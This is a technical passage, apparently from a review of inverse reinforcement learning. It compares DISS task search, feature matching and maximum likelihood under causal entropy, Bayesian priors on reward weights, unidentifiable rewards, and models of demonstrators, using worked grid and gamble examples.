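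One baseline lists automata in order of size and scores each one, and it may skip those that reject the demonstrations. The other is DISS with random pivots, which ignores the gradient's size but still uses its sign to choose the label.

Each result in the thesis is the median of five runs. With a low β, DISS took 10 to 30 iterations to find its lowest-energy automaton in the monolithic variant. In the incremental variant it typically took one or two, compared with 13 for listing automata by size. The search became less efficient as β rose, which is good evidence that the size of the gradient carries useful information.

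The 2021 paper also gives running times in seconds:

| Method | Monolithic | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 | 353 |
| DISS with random pivots | 764 | 464 |
| Listing by size | 617 | 820 |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prefer to count iterations because DISS often returns to an automaton it has already scored, while listing never does. Computing the causal model for each new automaton takes up most of the running time, at about 4 to 10 seconds per automaton in the thesis.

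The incremental variant was an easy search problem because the observer's prior knowledge had already removed most of the difficulty. Listing by size found the best automaton on its 13th attempt. The monolithic variant is a better test of searching a large class, and there DISS was only 12% faster than listing by size.

Setting λ separately for each candidate, to bring its satisfaction probability as close as possible to 4/5, gave nearly identical results. The choice between a fixed λ and a fixed p reversed the ranking in the one-decision example, but it seems to have mattered little on this grid.

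### How good were the learned tasks?

In both variants, the best automaton contained the drying rule. In the 2021 paper, the monolithic search also found that touching lava means permanent failure, which caused a large drop in energy at iteration 15. The thesis makes this easier to find because its sampler can ban a colour that appears only in failures.

The learned automata differ from the true task in what they allow after the robot recharges. The demonstrations contain almost no evidence about this, because a robot that reaches the leftmost charger on this grid has no time to do anything else that matters. Many of the competing automata have exactly the same energy. They could make different predictions on another grid where the robot could continue from a charger into water.

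A later study, *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), reports a less favourable result. It repeated the search on the same example and marked the energy of the true task on its plots. DISS alone never matched that energy within the iteration limit. The thesis's plots can't show whether the best automaton found there was as good as the true one, because the thesis rescales its energies.

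The 2025 study then added a language model, which read a description of the task and answered questions about whether particular colour sequences were acceptable. With more of these questions per iteration, the final energy tended to be lower, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. The demonstrations remained useful even when the description contained every rule. The search still needed 5 to 15 iterations to find a good automaton, because the language model made mistakes that the labels from DISS helped to correct.

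### The missing comparison

These experiments measure how quickly a search finds a low-energy task, not how well that task predicts new behaviour, so they don't test for overfitting. All the DISS experiments also use the same true task and grid.

They also do not compare the causal model with the path model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had used the path model in 2017, but with a different algorithm that searched a fixed pool of candidates. The same loop would behave differently under the path model, where a demonstration's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all paths. At a fixed λ, adding any undemonstrated path to the task increases the total and makes every complete demonstration less likely. The second instruction therefore disappears, and an untaken slip becomes another path to remove even if the robot could have recovered from it.

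In the one-decision example, DISS would add the detour under the causal model but not under the path model. One could test the thesis's intuition about overfitting directly by running DISS with each model on the same demonstrations and scoring the learned tasks on new demonstrations, preferably on a grid with a different layout.

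## Do numerical rewards overfit when demonstrations are few?

Fitting a reward to weighted features involves adjusting only a few numbers, which leaves less room for memorising paths than choosing freely among tasks does. The weights can still be badly wrong when there are few demonstrations. When actions have partly random outcomes, the standard causal-entropy method can also treat outcomes the robot reached by luck as if they were its goals.

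### Matching features and maximising likelihood

The fitting algorithm described earlier adjusts the weights until the predicted feature averages equal the observed ones. An observer could instead choose the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) worked out when the two methods give the same answer.

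The earlier formula for path probabilities under the causal model gives

surprisal of the actions = V(start) − R(path) + luck.

As before, luck adds up how far the soft values of the states the robot reached exceeded their expected values. Averaging over the demonstrations, and writing the reward as weights θₖ times features, gives

average surprisal = (V(start) − Σₖ θₖ F̃ₖ) + average luck.

Maximum likelihood minimises the left-hand side, while feature matching minimises the bracket. The bracket's slope with respect to θₖ is E[Fₖ] − F̃ₖ, the predicted average minus the observed one. The bracket is also the log loss in the earlier worst-case guarantee, which covered only policies whose averages exactly match those observed.

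In a deterministic world every path has zero luck, so the two methods agree on any set of demonstrations. With unlimited data they agree in random worlds too, because luck then averages to zero. With a few demonstrations from a random world, they can disagree. **The causal model's likelihood subtracts luck, but feature matching does not.**

However, feature matching has a computational advantage because its objective is convex in the reward, so suitable downhill steps lead to the best weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood can lack this property when transitions are random. Their counterexample has two steps, two weights and one demonstration, in which the robot takes an action that could lead to either of two states. The surprisal is 1.29 at one pair of weights and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill is therefore not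 guaranteed to find the best weights.

### Two lucky wins

A small example, not taken from the cited work, shows how much luck can matter. A robot chooses between a risky action that wins with probability 0.1 and a safe action that never wins. The only feature is winning, with weight w. The causal model gives the risky action a soft value of 0.1w and the safe action 0, so the robot chooses the risky action with probability e^(0.1w)/(1 + e^(0.1w)).

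Suppose the robot doesn't care about winning and picks at random. In ten demonstrations it takes the risk five times and wins twice.

The likelihood depends only on the choices, which split evenly, so maximum likelihood gives w = 0 and correctly predicts a risky choice half the time. Feature matching instead tries to match a win rate of 0.2. Even a robot that always took the risk would win only 0.1 of the time, so every update raises the weight, and the predicted probability of a risky choice approaches 1.

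The decomposition explains the difference. A win is worth 0.9w more than the risky action's expected reward, and a loss is worth 0.1w less. Two wins and three losses therefore add up to 1.5w of luck, or 0.15w per demonstration. Feature matching minimises log(1 + e^(0.1w)) − 0.2w. Adding the luck per demonstration gives the average surprisal, log(1 + e^(0.1w)) − 0.05w, which is smallest at w = 0.

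A penalty on large weights keeps the fitted weight finite. With a penalty of 0.005w² per demonstration, the fitted weight is about 12.3, and the model predicts a risky choice 77% of the time. On new choices by this robot, the average log loss of that prediction is 0.18 nats per choice higher than that of the correct one.

Two wins in five risky choices is unusual, but the problem doesn't depend on an unusual sample. Ten demonstrations can only produce win rates that are multiples of 0.1, while a robot that sometimes takes each action has a win rate strictly between 0 and 0.1. Without a penalty, feature matching therefore has no finite solution for *any* set of ten demonstrations. The table shows the predicted probability of a risky choice after five risky and five safe demonstrations:

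| Wins in five risky choices | Chance of this | Maximum likelihood | Feature matching with penalty | Path model, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 7% | 50% | 77% | 58% |

The path model does better here than penalised feature matching with causal entropy. It can fit two wins by raising the probability of winning a gamble from 10% to 35%, so luck affects the predicted policy less. But the example favours the path model, because the two models make the same predictions for a robot that doesn't care about the outcome. In the earlier gamble, where the agent did care, fitting the path model gave the wrong weight even with unlimited data.

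A method based on causal entropy can overfit to chance outcomes in the demonstrations. The error comes from how the observer fits the weights. Fitting the same causal model by maximum likelihood avoids this error.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Chance variation averages out as the number of demonstrations grows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that feature matching improves faster than earlier guarantees implied. They measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's actual paths and the predicted ones, minus the part that would remain even with the best weights. With n demonstrations, this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the new bound by a factor of about ten and the old one by about three. The squared error in the weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/n,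 if errors count for more when they change the predictions more.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weights and features are bounded, the demonstrations are independent, and the transition probabilities are known. It also assumes that every change in the weights changes the predicted behaviour. It doesn't require the robot to follow the causal model or the demonstrations to cover every state.

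The size of the error at a given n depends on a quantity called the effective dimension. If the robot follows the causal model in a deterministic world, the effective dimension is the number of weights (with the level of randomness fixed at 1, as before). Random transitions increase it under feature matching but not under maximum likelihood.

In the gamble, the effective dimension is 19 under feature matching and 1 under maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimates the probability of a risky choice as the share of risky choices, which has variance 0.25/n. Feature matching estimates it as the win rate divided by 0.1, which has variance 0.0475/(0.01n) = 4.75/n. In large samples, feature matching therefore needs 19 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood to be equally accurate.

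For d weights and a robot that follows the causal model, no method can reliably reduce the squared error below the order of d/n. Feature matching is therefore close to the best possible in deterministic worlds, but a gap remains in random ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close it, but without convexity they can't say whether an observer could find the best weights in reasonable time. They leave open whether any method is both as accurate as possible and practical to compute.

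These results reveal little about very small samples. The 1/n bound applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations, which is about 5,600 for the gamble with the constants in the proof and 95% confidence. Another version of the theorem has no minimum, but for ten demonstrations of the gamble it allows an excess of more than 1,700 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error is surely much smaller in most cases. The paper has no experiments and calls for empirical work on how the theory carries over to practical problems.

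### A prior on the weights

The penalty in the gamble has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the observer's prior for a weight is a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The negative logarithm of this prior is w²/(2v) plus a constant, so MAP inference chooses the weight that minimises

total surprisal of the demonstrated actions + w²/(2v).

For m demonstrations, this is a penalty of w²/(2mv) per demonstration, where v is the prior variance. A penalty of 0.005w² with ten demonstrations corresponds to a prior variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. With a thousand demonstrations, the same prior gives a penalty of 0.00005w² per demonstration, so the prior has less influence as the number of demonstrations grows.

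A squared penalty on the weights loosens the feature constraints, as the slack described earlier does. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization and an Application to Species Distribution Modeling* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) sets out the general theory for ordinary maximum entropy. The observer maximises entropy minus a term proportional to the squared gap between predicted and observed averages. For a penalty of cw², that term is the squared gap divided by 4c, and at the solution the gap equals 2cw. In the gamble, the observed win rate is 0.2 and the predicted rate is 0.077, so the gap is 0.123, which is 0.01 times the weight. The fixed-width slack in Chen and Ziebart's method corresponds instead to a penalty on the absolute value of the weight.

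Dudík and colleagues needed such penalties to predict where bird species live from records of sightings, often a hundred or fewer. Some of their features record whether a measurement, such as the average temperature, exceeds a threshold. With a feature for every possible threshold, exact matching forces the model to predict the species only at temperatures where someone has already recorded it. A task that lists the demonstrated paths overfits in the same way. They prove that with an absolute-value penalty, the loss on new data exceeds that of the best weights by at most the order of √((ln k)/m), for k features and m records. Going from ten features to a thousand multiplies this bound by only about 1.7.

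Ordinary maximum entropy, as in the gamble, allows any distribution over the possible outcomes, including the sample's own, which matches the observed averages. Their causal model allows only distributions that a policy can produce in the given environment, and there may be none that matches the averages of a lucky sample.

This is why a prior only partly corrects feature matching in random worlds. In the gamble, the weight of 12.3 is nearly four standard deviations from the prior's mean because of luck. Feature matching with a Gaussian penalty is MAP inference only when there is no luck. Otherwise, the bracketed term in the decomposition is not the surprisal. With the causal likelihood and the same prior, the MAP weight is 0.

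A prior still helps prevent overfitting to chance patterns in the choices. A robot that picks at random has a 1 in 16 chance of taking the risk in all four demonstrations. When that happens, maximum likelihood predicts that the robot will always take the risk, while MAP inference with the same prior variance of 10 predicts a risky choice 55% of the time.

### What a good prior achieves

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that several earlier methods are MAP inference with different likelihoods and priors. The 2008 path model, for example, uses a uniform prior, which treats all rewards in the allowed range as equally plausible in advance. Choi and Kim could therefore keep that model's likelihood and change only the prior.

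The test used grids where a move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. Each reward had one weight per region of the grid, and the observer saw ten 50-step demonstrations by an optimal agent. The table shows the results on the 24-by-24 grid. The weight error is the distance between the true and learned weights, and the value loss is how much worse an agent does by following the learned reward.

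| Number of weights | Weight error, uniform prior | Weight error, Gaussian prior | Value loss, uniform prior | Value loss, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6.05 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 144 | 11.98 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 576 | 22.11 | 2.33 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The weight errors exaggerate the prior's benefit. The true weights had a variance of 0.1, so setting all 36 to zero would give an error of about 1.9, a third of the path model's. The path model's error is probably this large because the demonstrating agent always acts optimally. Larger weights make the model's predictions closer to deterministic, so the fit inflates all the weights, even if their proportions are roughly right. The value loss better measures how useful the rewards are, and the prior reduces it by 27 to 42%.

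Even that improvement is close to a best case, because Choi and Kim gave the method the Gaussian distribution from which they had drawn the true weights. A real observer would have to guess that distribution. Choi and Kim also didn't test the causal model, so their experiment compares priors, not entropies.

Choi and Kim prefer the MAP reward to the average of all rewards weighted by their posterior probability, the estimate they take from Ramachandran and Amir's method. In one example, an agent moves along a chain of five states, with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0.1 at the start. The demonstrations show it heading for the far end from every state. Many rewards that conflict with this behaviour keep some posterior probability, and including them shifts the average so far that its best policy keeps the agent at the start. The MAP reward leads to the right policy.

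Instead of averaging the rewards, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample many rewards from the full posterior, which preserves the uncertainty that a single MAP estimate omits. They sample action values and compute the rewards from them, because this takes much less computation than planning to find the action values for each reward.

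### Rewards that no demonstration can tell apart

Some errors remain even with unlimited demonstrations and perfectly estimated averages. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and pressing the left one takes it to a charger. One candidate reward gives 1 point for pressing left, and another gives 1 point for being at the charger. Both predict the same behaviour, so they give every demonstration the same likelihood. If an engineer then swaps the buttons' wiring, the first reward predicts that the robot will still favour the left button, while the second predicts that it will switch to the right.

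Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied this ambiguity for the causal model in 2021, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the analysis to continuous states and actions. Take any function ψ of the state that is zero after the last step, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)].

This raises V(s) and every Q(s, a) by the same amount, ψ(s), so the action probabilities do not change. In the button example, ψ is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. Apart from situations that never occur, changes of this form are the only ones that cannot be detected from the demonstrations.

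A prior picks one of the indistinguishable rewards without any evidence that it is the right one. If the robot's reward has one weight for pressing left and another for being at the charger, the demonstrations determine only the sum of the two. If that sum is 1, a Gaussian prior centred on zero splits it evenly, because two weights of 1/2 have the smallest sum of squares. After the rewiring, pressing left and pressing right each earn 1/2, so the observer predicts that the robot will be indifferent. A robot that values the charger at 1 would press right 73% of the time.

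The remedy is to combine information from several environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Cao and colleagues reduced the ambiguity this way. Here, demonstrations reveal the sum of the two weights under the original wiring and their difference under the new wiring. Choosing causal entropy over path entropy doesn't help, because the buttons always work and so the two models agree.

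### A wrong model of the agent

An observer can also go wrong by misunderstanding how the robot makes decisions. Suppose the robot in the gamble values a win at 1 but believes the risky action wins 30% of the time, when it actually wins 10% of the time. The robot then takes the risk with probability 0.57. An observer who assumes the robot knows the true odds concludes, after enough demonstrations, that it values a win at 3. If the robot later faces a gamble that both know wins half the time, the observer predicts a risky choice with probability 0.82, but the true probability is 0.62.

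Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to hope for a model of human behaviour without such errors. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, but people tend to discount differently and are often sensitive to risk. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model of the agent leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one. Skalse and Abate derive conditions for how far behaviour can depart from three standard models, including the causal model, before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

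One response is to also infer the agent's beliefs. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses MAP estimation to infer both the reward and the agent's own model of its environment, with a prior that sets how accurate the observer expects this model to be. In the gamble, the robot's choices reveal only the product of the value of a win and the believed chance of winning. A value of 1 with a belief of 30% fits as well as a value of 3 with a belief of 10%. The estimate depends heavily on the prior unless the observer also sees the robot in other situations.

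### Features that stop working

A reward can also reflect a habit of the demonstrators that has nothing to do with their goal. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) study this problem when the demonstrations come from several experts. They look for features whose link to good behaviour stays the same from one expert to another. Their use of "causal" refers to structural causal models, which describe which variables influence which others, while in causal entropy the word refers to the order in which the agent learns things.

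In their grid world, three groups of experts travel between opposite corners, each group by its own path. The text gives the group sizes as 40, 10 and 1 demonstrations (a figure caption gives other numbers). Pooling the data makes the most common path look much better than the others. If these were the only three paths and the world were deterministic, the first path's reward would have to be ln 40 ≈ 3.7 higher than the third's to match the text's frequencies, although all three groups want to reach the same corner.

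Their remedy keeps the groups separate and adds a penalty for each:

penalty = ‖feature averages in the group − predicted feature averages‖².

A neural network learns the features, and the penalty pushes it towards features for which the same prediction fits every group, such as reaching the corner rather than using a particular path.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning overfitted the common paths both without a penalty and with a squared penalty on the weights (equivalent to a Gaussian prior). With the new penalty, the learned reward reflected all three paths. This suggests that a Gaussian prior doesn't remove a bias that the data consistently support. The evidence is thin, however, because Ovinnikov and colleagues judged the rewards by looking at maps of them and show only one strength of the squared penalty.

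They also tested five simulated robots. For each, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed physical properties such as the robot's mass or the ground's friction, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The invariance penalty improved performance across a wide range of mass changes for three of the robots and did not reduce it for the other two.

A learned reward can transfer badly. A four-legged robot with altered masses scored 581 on average when trained on an unpenalised reward from adversarial IRL, against 3,168 for the expert. A penalty that only makes the reward smoother raised this to 1,194. For both learned rewards, the spread in scores was larger than the average. Ovinnikov and colleagues report that the invariance penalty did better than both, but they chose its strength separately for each robot and tried four non-zero values, compared with two for the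 smoothness penalty, so part of the advantage may come from trying more values.
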